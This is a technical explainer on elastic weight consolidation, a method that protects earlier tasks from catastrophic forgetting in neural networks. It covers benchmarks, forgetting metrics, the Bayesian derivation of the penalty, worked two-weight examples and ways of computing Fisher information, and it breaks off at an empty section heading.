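# Elastic weight consolidation: how it protects earlier learning, what it requires and where it fails

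## Catastrophic forgetting and the rules of continual learning

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training one neural network on several tasks in turn while preserving its performance on the earlier ones. While the network learns a new task, EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it at the AI company DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Van de Ven reports in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) that a large proportion of studies in the field still use EWC as a baseline.

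Elastic weight consolidation addresses catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on a new one. A task here is a dataset or environment on which the network trains for a period, after which its data are no longer available. Research on learning tasks in sequence is called continual learning, or sometimes lifelong or incremental learning.

### Why training on task B overwrites task A

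A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. What it computes depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that can run into the millions or far more. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a single number that is high when the network gives the correct labels low probability. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

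new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the procedure stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Catastrophic forgetting arises because the loss covers only the data at hand. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) gives the example of a network that first learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then twos from threes. Training on the second pair will very likely change some weights that were essential for the first, and the new loss has no term that measures the damage.

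A model with just two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Let w₁ and w₂ both start at 0, let the loss on task A be (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and let the loss on task B be (w₁ − 3)². Gradient descent on A moves both weights equally and settles at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, where the loss on A is zero. Training on B then moves w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the loss on B does not depend on w₂. This brings the loss on B to zero but raises the loss on A to (3 + 1 − 2)² = 4, its value before any training. Both losses would be zero at w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1, and gradient descent on their sum would have found these weights.

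The same holds for real networks. Zenke and Laborieux point out that a network that forgets zeros and ones while learning twos and threes can learn all ten digits if the training batches mix them. The forgetting therefore comes from the order in which the data arrive, combined with a learning rule that uses only the current batch, rather than from a lack of capacity in the network.

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that small networks lost earlier material drastically after only a little training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget so much less. Interest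 in the problem lapsed in the early years of deep learning. Goodfellow and colleagues helped revive it with *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), which compared many networks on three pairs of tasks that varied in how similar the two tasks were.

### The rules

An obvious way to prevent forgetting is to keep all the old data and retrain on everything, which companies often do at considerable cost. Continual learning deals with cases where this is too expensive or not allowed. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) describes a diagnostic system that one hospital trains and a second hospital refines, but the first hospital's patient records are not allowed to leave the building. Another example in the paper is a Mars rover that has to adapt to loose soil and still cope with rock, but cannot practise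 on rock again without driving back to it.

The usual rules of continual learning follow from cases like these. Tasks arrive one after another. The network may train on a task's data many times, in shuffled order, but can no longer use the data once the task ends. It must still perform well on every task so far. Memory and computation should not grow much as tasks accumulate, because otherwise storing all the data or training a new network for each task would count as a solution.

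Published experiments relax these rules fairly often. Some methods keep a small sample of old data, and in the Atari video-game experiments of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the network returned to the same games several times. Tuning can also break the rules, though less visibly. Most methods have a setting that determines how strongly they protect old tasks, and researchers commonly choose it by trying several values and checking accuracy on held-out data from all the tasks. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) object in *A continual learning survey* that a real continual learner would no longer have those data, so the results may be too optimistic to reproduce under the actual rules.

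Farquhar and Gal proposed five conditions for a fair test of continual learning: later tasks resemble earlier ones, all tasks share one set of outputs, the model is not told which task it faces at test time, it cannot retrain on old tasks without restriction, and there are more than two tasks. They wrote in 2018 that no method of EWC's type had yet performed well under all five.

### Keeping the old against learning the new

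Freezing every weight in a network prevents forgetting, but it also stops the network from learning anything new. The literature calls the tension between retaining old knowledge (stability) and taking in new knowledge (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. Every method has to balance the two, and a single average score can hide the balance it strikes. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two networks tested on two tasks. One scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new, while the other, which is completely rigid, scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new, so both average 50%.

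De Lange and colleagues sort the remedies into three families, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still uses much the same division.

- **Penalties on change** (regularisation) add a term to the loss that grows when the network departs from what it learned before; EWC belongs here.
- **Replay** mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training.
- **Separate parameters** (parameter isolation) reserve some weights for each task, either inside a fixed network or by adding new ones.

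A penalty is appealing because the other two approaches have drawbacks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that replay is impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Networks that add parts have a similar difficulty. In *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, McCaffary (2021) notes that the number of weights in progressive neural networks, a well-known design, rises with every task. Methods with separate parameters also typically need each input's task to be identified so that they can switch on the right parameters.

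### Three test settings

Whether the network gets that information at test time matters a great deal. The standard illustration is split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, divided into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose a network has trained on all five pairs in order and now receives an image of a 3.

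In **task-incremental learning**, the network is told that the image comes from the second pair and only has to choose between 2 and 3. It usually has a separate output layer, or head, for each task.

In **domain-incremental learning**, the network is not given the digit's pair and does not need to infer it, because every task has the same possible answers. For the digit pairs, each task might be to classify digits as even or odd.

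In **class-incremental learning**, the network must choose among all the classes seen so far, here all ten digits. It has to tell a 3 from an 8, even though no batch of training data contained both.

In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran split MNIST in all three settings. They ran each experiment 20 times, randomly assigning digits to pairs each time. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training, for a network with no protection against forgetting and for one trained on all the digits together.

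| Setting | Choice for an image of a 3 | One task after another | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 2 or 3 | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | even or odd | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | any of 0 to 9 | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The two lower figures in the middle column are close to what complete forgetting would produce. A network that recognises only the latest pair of digits gets two of the ten digits right, or about 20%. If a network is perfect on the latest pair but guesses between even and odd on the other four pairs, it averages 60%.

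The task-incremental figure reflects milder forgetting. If accuracy on the latest pair is near 100%, the earlier pairs must still average about 80%. But how much a network forgets depends on the details of training as well as on the setting. In the earlier split MNIST experiments of Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, which also used separate heads, accuracy on zeros and ones dropped close to chance after training on the second pair.

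A good score in the task-incremental setting is also less impressive than it looks, because when the task is known, one can divide the weights among five small, separate networks that cannot interfere with each other. Such networks scored 99.6% in the same study. EWC comes close to that in the task-incremental setting but fails almost completely in the class-incremental one.

### Split and permuted benchmarks

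Researchers build split benchmarks from other image collections in the same way. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour images in 10 and 100 classes. Split CIFAR-10 usually has five tasks of two classes, and the version of split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison had ten tasks of ten. These benchmarks are harder even without forgetting. In class-incremental learning on split CIFAR-100, a network trained on all the tasks together reached 49.8% accuracy, while one trained on them in sequence without protection against forgetting reached 7.7%.

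Each new task in Permuted MNIST applies a new random reordering of the 28 × 28 = 784 pixel positions to every image. The labels stay the same, so a scrambled 3 is still labelled 3. In a fully connected network, every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, so the original layout has no advantage. The tasks are therefore equally difficult, but each needs a different solution. Because the ten possible answers never change, this is normally a domain-incremental test.

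Kirkpatrick and colleagues used permuted MNIST for their main supervised experiments. With plain SGD, performance on the first permutation fell quickly once training switched to the second, and it fell further with more training and each added task.

Farquhar and Gal consider permuted MNIST an unrealistic best case. Scrambled images look unlike anything the network has seen before, so it starts each new task uncertain. New situations in the real world tend to look confusingly like old ones, so the network makes confident mistakes, which change how it learns the new task. In their rover example, permuted MNIST is equivalent to randomly rewiring every sensor each time the rover reaches new terrain.

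Some experimental evidence supports the suspicion that permuted MNIST is an easy benchmark. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, saw less forgetting across three permutations than across digits rotated by 0, 40 and 90 degrees. With rotations of only 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the results were nearly the same as with permutations, so the relation between task similarity and forgetting is not simple. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explores this relation with a version of the benchmark that scrambles only a square of adjustable size, and cites earlier work that predicts the most forgetting between two tasks of intermediate similarity. Permuted MNIST had largely dropped out of use by 2022 as too artificial, according to van de Ven and colleagues, but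 much of the early evidence for EWC rests on it.

### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

To score a method, researchers test the network on all the tasks so far each time it finishes one. Take a network with these hypothetical accuracies:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 98% | | |
| Task 2 | 80% | 97% | |
| Task 3 | 62% | 85% | 96% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (62 + 85 + 96) / 3 = 81%.

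*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting on a task as the network's best accuracy on it before the latest round of training, minus its current accuracy. For example, suppose a network has learned three tasks, and its accuracy has fallen from a best of 98% to 62% on task 1 and from 97% to 85% on task 2. Forgetting is 98 − 62 = 36 points on task 1 and 97 − 85 = 12 points on task 2, so average forgetting is (36 + 12) / 2 = 24 points. The average leaves out task 3 because the network has not trained on anything since learning it.

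*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines a closely related measure, backward transfer, as the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after the network learned that task. Here it is −24 points. The two measures differ when later training first helps an old task and then harms it. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the network learns the other three. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7.

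Neither number measures how well the network learned the new tasks in the first place. Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure for this, called intransigence. They train a reference network on all the data together, then subtract the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task from the reference network's. If the reference network scored 98% on task 3, intransigence in the table would be 2 points.

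The measures need to be read together, because a network may forget little only because it has learned little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an unprotected network on 20 tasks of rotated digits, with 1,000 examples in each. After one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08 and average accuracy was 0.53. With five passes per task, backward transfer was −0.40 and average accuracy was 0.43. These figures imply that accuracy just after learning a task rose from roughly 60% to roughly 80%, so the extra passes taught the network more about each task, but the additional forgetting outweighed this gain. When the same network saw the data of all 20 tasks in shuffled order, going from one pass to five raised its accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89.

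## How the penalty works

EWC adds a penalty to the loss for task B. The penalty grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of task A. In *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) compare this to attaching springs to the weights, hence the word "elastic". Each spring ties a weight to its old value, with a stiffness proportional to the weight's importance.

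The term "consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the synapses between its neurons strengthen, and the small outgrowths that carry them, called dendritic spines, get bigger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which the enlarged spines persisted through later learning, and in which mice lost a skill after experimenters selectively erased the spines. EWC imitates this persistence by making important weights harder to change. In their 2017 post, Kirkpatrick and colleagues hoped that EWC's success would support the neuroscientific theory of consolidation. But a penalty can work in an artificial network whether or not that theory is right about mice, so neither is evidence for the other. Van de Ven calls the method only "loosely inspired" by such theories. The case for EWC rests on a probability argument and on experiments with artificial networks.

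### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Let θ stand for all the weights in the network, θᵢ for a single weight, and D_A and D_B for the training data of the two tasks. Bayesian statistics treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The distribution before training is the prior, and the distribution after taking the data into account is the posterior. For two datasets that arrive one after the other, Bayes' rule gives

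p(θ | D_A, D_B) = p(D_B | θ) × p(θ | D_A) / p(D_B | D_A)

The posterior after task A, p(θ | D_A), serves here as the prior for task B. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns the product into a sum:

−log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = −log p(D_B | θ) − log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on task B, L_B(θ), because training a classifier normally means minimising the negative log-probability of the correct labels. The constant, log p(D_B | D_A), does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as log p(D_B), a harmless error that Huszár (2017) corrects in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*.

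The argument so far is exact. By the same rule, −log p(θ | D_A) equals the loss on task A minus the log of the original prior, plus another constant. Minimising the right-hand side is therefore equivalent to training on both tasks at once, which does not cause forgetting. However, p(θ | D_A) has a value for every possible setting of the weights, and computing that value for a new setting requires A's data. EWC therefore needs a substitute that is small enough to store.

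### A Gaussian around the old weights

Training on task A ends at some weights θ*_A, which become the anchor. Close to the anchor, a smooth function is approximately a constant plus a slope term plus a curvature term. If the anchor is a minimum of −log p(θ | D_A), the slope there is zero, which leaves

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

where δᵢ = θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ is the distance that weight i has moved. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, or bell curve. This one is centred on the anchor and is narrow in the directions where the curvature is high, meaning that A's data leave little freedom there. Statisticians call this step the Laplace approximation.

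The full Hessian is too large to store for most networks. The network in the main experiment of Kirkpatrick and colleagues had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs. That makes 478,410 weights (counting the constant that each unit adds to its input), so the Hessian has about 229 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, one per weight, and treats the rest as zero.

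EWC also avoids computing second derivatives, using the Fisher information instead:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)², evaluated at θ*_A

The average runs over inputs x from task A and, for each input, over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. This average squared slope is the Fisher information, and it equals the average curvature of −log p. The second derivative of log p is (∂²p)/p − (∂ log p)². Averaging over labels means multiplying by p and summing, which turns the first term into the sum of ∂²p over all labels. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves minus the average squared slope, and the sign becomes positive for −log p.

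The equality holds for labels drawn from the network's predictions, whereas the loss on task A uses the labels in the dataset. Huszár assumes at this step that the network predicts the dataset's labels almost perfectly, in which case the two curvatures agree. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note another advantage of the Fisher information, which is that it can never be negative. A negative importance would make the penalty fall as a weight moved away from its old value.

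Finally, Fᵢ is an average per example, while the posterior reflects all N_A examples in task A's dataset, so Hᵢᵢ is roughly N_A × Fᵢ plus a contribution from the original prior. EWC drops the prior's contribution and replaces N_A with an adjustable penalty strength, λ. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

If L_B is a sum over examples, the derivation suggests λ = N_A. Most software averages the loss instead, so the penalty must also be divided by N_B, the number of examples in task B. This gives λ = N_A/N_B, which is 1 when the datasets are the same size. In practice, researchers tune λ.

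### The same penalty without probabilities

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives nearly the same formula from a different premise, that training on task B should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. If the weights move by a small δ, the loss on an example changes by approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient of that example's loss at the anchor. Squaring this change and averaging over the old examples gives a quadratic penalty. Its diagonal entries are average squared gradients computed with the labels in the dataset, known as the empirical Fisher, which many implementations of EWC use to measure each weight's importance.

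This argument needs neither Bayes' rule nor curvature, and it works whether or not the anchor is a minimum. But it gives the penalty a slightly different purpose, because squaring the change discourages lowering the loss on an old example as much as raising it. The argument still relies on the weights moving only slightly, and EWC's diagonal version still discards the interactions between them.

### The algorithm

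For two tasks, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the network on task A in the usual way.
2. Store a copy of the weights as the anchor, θ*_A.
3. Pass examples from task A through the network, compute the squared gradient of the log-probability for each weight, and store the averages as the importance values Fᵢ.
4. Discard task A's data.
5. Train on task B, starting from the anchor. At each step, add λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ) to the gradient of B's loss for each weight, then update the weights.
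6. Before moving to another task, repeat steps 2 to 4 for task B, and include both tasks in the next penalty.

Consolidation happens in steps 2 and 3, which store two numbers for every weight in the network. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of training examples.

The penalty has no effect at the first step on task B, because no weight has moved yet. As a weight moves away from its task A value, the penalty pulls it back more strongly, and training settles where this pull balances the gradient of task B's loss. Under the same gradient, a weight with ten times the importance moves a tenth as far, and a weight with zero importance moves freely.

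A very strong penalty can also make training unstable. If the learning rate multiplied by λFᵢ exceeds 2, each gradient step on the penalty alone moves the weight past the anchor and leaves it further away than before. Loke and colleagues found that very high values of λ sometimes made the loss diverge.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose the loss on task A is ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1θ₂²]. Training on A ends at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0, where this loss is zero. The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so moving the first weight away from its trained value raises the loss a hundred times as much as moving the second by the same amount. Let the loss on task B be ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)², which is zero when the weights add up to 3.

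Plain gradient descent on B moves both weights equally, since they have the same gradient, and stops at (2, 1). The loss on B is then zero, but moving the first weight by 1 has raised the loss on A to 5.05.

An equal penalty protects both weights with the same strength. A natural choice is 5.05, the average of the two curvatures, which also gives the lowest sum of the two losses of any equal penalty. Both weights again move by the same amount, but only 0.28.

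EWC uses the curvatures 10 and 0.1 as the importance values. With λ = 1, training ends where both of these gradients are zero:

(θ₁ + θ₂ − 3) + 10(θ₁ − 1) = 0

(θ₁ + θ₂ − 3) + 0.1θ₂ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₂ = 100(θ₁ − 1), so the second weight moves a hundred times as far as the first. Substituting this back gives θ₁ − 1 = 2/111, or about 0.018, and θ₂ ≈ 1.80.

| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
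|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Plain descent | (2, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty, strength 5.05 | (1.28, 0.28) | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.02, 1.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 |

EWC does better on both tasks than the equal penalty because it makes almost all of the change to the unimportant weight. A larger λ shifts the balance towards the old task. At λ = 10, the loss on A falls to 0.05 and the loss on B rises to 0.50.

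In this example, EWC with λ = 1 finds the same weights as joint training on A and B. This happens because of three conditions that are not guaranteed in a real network: the loss on A is exactly quadratic, its minimum is at the anchor, and it has no term that multiplies the two weights together.

### Four premises

| Premise | What EWC needs it for |
|---|---|
| Training on A ended at a minimum | The slope term disappears, leaving only curvature to store |
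| The loss on A is close to quadratic | Curvature measured at the anchor still applies where training on B ends |
| Weights affect the loss on A independently | One number per weight can replace the full Hessian |
| A good solution for B lies near the anchor | The network can learn B without leaving the region where it performs well on A |

If training on A stops short of a minimum, the loss on A still has a slope at the anchor, and the penalty omits it. Small steps up that slope raise the loss in proportion to their length, but the penalty grows only with the square of the length, so it underestimates the increase in loss.

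Many methods besides EWC assume a nearly quadratic loss. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning (2020)* analyses a family of them as storing a quadratic approximation to the old loss, and explicitly assumes that the approximation is valid. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning (2023)* tests this assumption on rotated MNIST digits by comparing predicted with actual forgetting. The prediction was generally more accurate at a low learning rate, which keeps the weights closer to their old values. The approximation broke down beyond a certain distance from the old minimum.

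Curvature measured at the anchor goes out of date as the weights move, but it is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) found that even a penalty with the full Fisher matrix lost more accuracy on the old task than their own method, which estimates most of the curvature afresh during training. They suspect that outdated curvature is the reason. But in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) used the old data to recalculate the curvature for all earlier tasks at the latest weights, and this made no significant difference over 50 permuted MNIST tasks.

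There is stronger evidence against treating the weights as independent. The earlier two-weight model of forgetting shows the problem. Its loss on task A was (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², with the anchor at (1, 1), and its loss on task B was (w₁ − 3)². Each weight has curvature 2 on task A, so EWC with λ = 1 adds (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² to the loss on B. Training then ends at (2, 1), where both task losses equal 1. Both would be zero at (3, −1), because lowering w₂ by as much as w₁ rises leaves A's loss unchanged. EWC misses this solution because it discards the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which contain this relation between the weights. Changing λ does not help, because B's loss does not depend on w₂ and the penalty keeps w₂ at 1.

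De Haan and colleagues measured how much the diagonal leaves out in a network small enough that they could compute its full Fisher matrix. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned two tasks from split MNIST. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two matrices are proportional, EWC's diagonal scored about 0.09 against the full matrix, and a matrix that gives every weight the same importance scored about 0.01. When a diagonal is taken from the full matrix itself, the square of this score is the diagonal's share of the sum of squared entries, so more than 99% of that sum lay off the diagonal. They adjusted training so that every method reached 90% accuracy on the second task after the same number of steps. EWC forgot less than plain training but more than a penalty with the full Fisher matrix.

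Keeping some of the interactions between weights that EWC ignores greatly improves accuracy on long task sequences. Ritter and colleagues kept those between weights in the same layer, approximating each layer's block of the Hessian by a product of two much smaller matrices. With this method, a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each averaged over 90% accuracy across the 50 permuted tasks, almost as high as with joint training. Methods that stored one importance value per weight, including EWC, did substantially worse. The diagonal simplification therefore lowers accuracy on long sequences, but it also keeps EWC simple and its computing requirements low.

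The remaining premise, that B has a good solution near the anchor, depends on the tasks as well as the method. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that it is likely to hold in a network with many more weights than it needs, because many settings of the weights then perform equally well. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (Aich, 2021) states the stronger assumption needed for longer sequences of tasks, which is that the regions of good solutions for all the tasks overlap. If they do not, even a perfect measure of importance cannot preserve performance on every task.

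Some experiments support the premise. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning (2020)* takes a network trained on one task and trains it further on that task and a second one together. On rotated MNIST and CIFAR, the loss stayed low along the straight line from the old weights to the joint solution. *Rehearsal revealed (2021)* also reports that training with stored examples of the first task ends in the same low-loss region as the original solution. Both results relied on data from the old task to find the shared solution. They make it plausible that such a solution exists for EWC to find, but training with a penalty instead of those data can still miss it.

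### The permuted MNIST experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on three permutations of MNIST. They trained the 478,410-weight network for 20 passes through each dataset at a learning rate of 0.001, and compared EWC with plain SGD and with an equal penalty on all weights.

The outcome resembled the two-weight example. Plain SGD forgot the earlier permutations. The equal penalty reduced forgetting of the first permutation considerably, but the network could no longer learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second well and kept its performance on the first. Comparing EWC with the equal penalty separates the benefit of measuring importance from the benefit of holding the weights back.

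A further experiment used longer sequences and compared EWC with SGD plus dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Earlier work with these standard techniques had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. To get the best results from dropout, Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched over network widths and learning rates and stopped training early. Dropout still failed to scale to more tasks, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly.

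The original paper shows these results only as curves. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) gives numbers for ten permutations and a larger network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In the domain-incremental setting, average accuracy was 78.5% without protection, 94.3% with EWC and 97.6% with joint training, so EWC closed about 83% of the gap between no protection and joint training.

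Giving each weight its own importance value helps on other benchmarks too. *Fishers for Free? (2025)* compares penalties that scale each weight separately with penalties that treat all weights alike, using three task-incremental set-ups, one of them based on CIFAR-100. Scaling by the Fisher information, or by a substitute that takes less compute, worked significantly better.

### Do different tasks use different weights?

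A network might retain several tasks by using separate weights for each or the same weights for all. To find out which, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a deeper network, with six hidden layers of 100 units, on pairs of tasks and compared the weights' importance values for the two tasks layer by layer.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" measures how much two tasks depend on the same weights. It rescales each task's importance values to add up to 1 and then computes an overlap between 0 and 1. For diagonal Fisher matrices, the overlap is the sum of √(F₁,ᵢ × F₂,ᵢ) over all weights, where F₁,ᵢ and F₂,ᵢ are the rescaled importance of weight i to the two tasks. In a layer with only two weights, for example, importance values of (0.9, 0.1) for one task and (0.1, 0.9) for the other give an overlap of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The overlap is 1 if the tasks have identical values and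 0 if they depend on entirely different weights.

In one pair, the tasks differed only in the arrangement of an 8 × 8 square of pixels in the middle of the image, about 8% of its area. The overlap was high in every layer. In the other pair, the scrambled square measured 26 × 26 pixels, about 86% of the image, and the overlap was much lower in the early layers. The layers near the output still shared weights. This fits the tasks, since scrambling changes the input but not the ten labels. However, the plot has no curve for an unprotected network, so it is hard to tell how much of this division EWC caused.

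### The 2025 replication

Loke and colleagues rebuilt the three-permutation experiment with the same layer sizes. They added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, because the original paper did not specify whether the network used it. They set the penalty strength λ to 10,000 or 20,000 for EWC and to 0.01 for the equal penalty. These values are not directly comparable, because EWC multiplies λ by the importance values, which can be very small.

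EWC again preserved the first task better than SGD or the equal penalty, though it sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well. Accuracy was lower than in the original results. Loke and colleagues suggest differences in tuning or architecture and their limited computing budget as possible reasons, and also raise the possibility that the original work used undisclosed training tricks. In their own comparison, SGD and the equal penalty used momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, while EWC did not. This may account for some of the difference between the methods.

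Across ten permutations, with ten passes through each dataset, EWC was significantly better than SGD only on the first task. Plain SGD forgot relatively little in this set-up, so there was less for a penalty to improve. On ten rotations of the digits, where forgetting was worse, EWC had a noticeable advantage on the first task and over all tasks together. De Haan and colleagues also found little benefit where forgetting was mild. They tested task-incremental split CIFAR-10 using a pretrained image network with fixed weights, and trained only the last layers. Plain SGD and EWC both averaged 95.5%.

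## Measuring which weights matter

EWC measures each weight's importance by the diagonal of the Fisher information. Van de Ven points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues described the implementation poorly and released no official code. Other researchers have therefore computed the diagonal in several ways, often under the same name.

### The Fisher information and the empirical Fisher

For a classifier, the average that defines the Fisher information can be written out in full:

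Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_y p(y | x) × (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here N is the number of examples in the old task. The inner sum covers every possible label, so the formula does not use the labels in the dataset.

A model with one weight w, one input and two labels, "yes" and "no", shows how this differs from similar quantities. The probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If p = 0.9 at the end of training, the slope of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.1 for "yes" and −p = −0.9 for "no".

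| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian (true curvature of the loss) | p(1 − p) | 0.09 |
| Fisher information | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² | 0.09 |
| Empirical Fisher, if the dataset's label is "yes" | 0.1² | 0.01 |
| Empirical Fisher, if the dataset's label is "no" | 0.9² | 0.81 |

The Fisher information equals the Hessian here, but in a deep network the two can differ. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show this for a network f that predicts a number. Let r be its error on an example, and let the loss be ½r². For a single weight, summing over examples,

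Hessian = Σ (∂f/∂θ)² + Σ r × ∂²f/∂θ²

Fisher information = Σ (∂f/∂θ)²

empirical Fisher = Σ r² × (∂f/∂θ)²

As the errors shrink, the Fisher information becomes a better approximation of the Hessian, while the empirical Fisher becomes a poor one because it goes to zero.

The empirical Fisher should agree with the Fisher information once the network has learned the task. In the yes/no model, suppose the dataset has ten copies of the input, nine labelled "yes" and one labelled "no". The empirical Fisher is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the Fisher information. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC for this reason, and because the exact calculation seemed to require too much computation.

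But the agreement requires predictions that match the true frequencies of the labels, and Kunstner and colleagues doubt that this happens often. A large network can fit almost every training label individually, which leaves gradients near zero. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In their examples with a simple linear classifier, the empirical Fisher approximated the Fisher information well for a model with 73% accuracy and poorly for models with at least 85%. They also reject the argument that the empirical Fisher saves computation, because drawing one label per example from the network's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information with the same amount of computation.

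Their paper is about optimisation methods that use curvature to choose each training step. The empirical Fisher may be less of a problem in EWC, since Wiest's derivation justifies it without relying on curvature. Experiments are needed to tell whether the difference matters for forgetting.

Inconsistent naming makes those experiments hard to compare. Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher information, because it averages over observed inputs. Conversely, *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) uses "Fisher Information Matrix" for what machine-learning researchers call the empirical Fisher, which uses labels from the data. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) does the same with its "diagonal Fisher", which it estimates from a random batch of fixed size.

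### Squaring before or after averaging

Many implementations depart further from the definition by averaging the gradients over a batch of examples and then squaring the result, instead of squaring each example's gradient before averaging. Suppose a weight has gradient +3 on one example and −3 on another. The average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. Changing this weight would affect the predictions on both examples, yet the batched calculation gives it no protection.

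Such cancellation is normal at the end of training, because the gradients of all the examples add up to zero at a minimum of the loss. If they average to zero and the batches are random, squaring the mean of 128 gradients gives, on average, about 1/128 of the correct value. A larger λ can make up for this if every weight's importance estimate shrinks by the same factor. But the estimate shrinks less for weights whose gradients still share a direction when training stops, so the relative values change too.

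Van de Ven traces the batched version to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library whose batch operations return only a batch's combined gradient. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use this version, so it is probably the most common in the literature.

Batching doesn't change the average result if the labels are sampled from the network's predictions. Suppose the network in the example above gives each of two labels probability ½, so that each example's gradient is +3 or −3 at random. The sum of the two gradients is 0 half the time and 6 or −6 otherwise, so its square averages 18, the same as 9 + 9. *Fishers for Free?* uses the general form of this result, from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. The bias comes from combining batches with the dataset's fixed labels, as these implementations typically do.

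### Van de Ven's comparison

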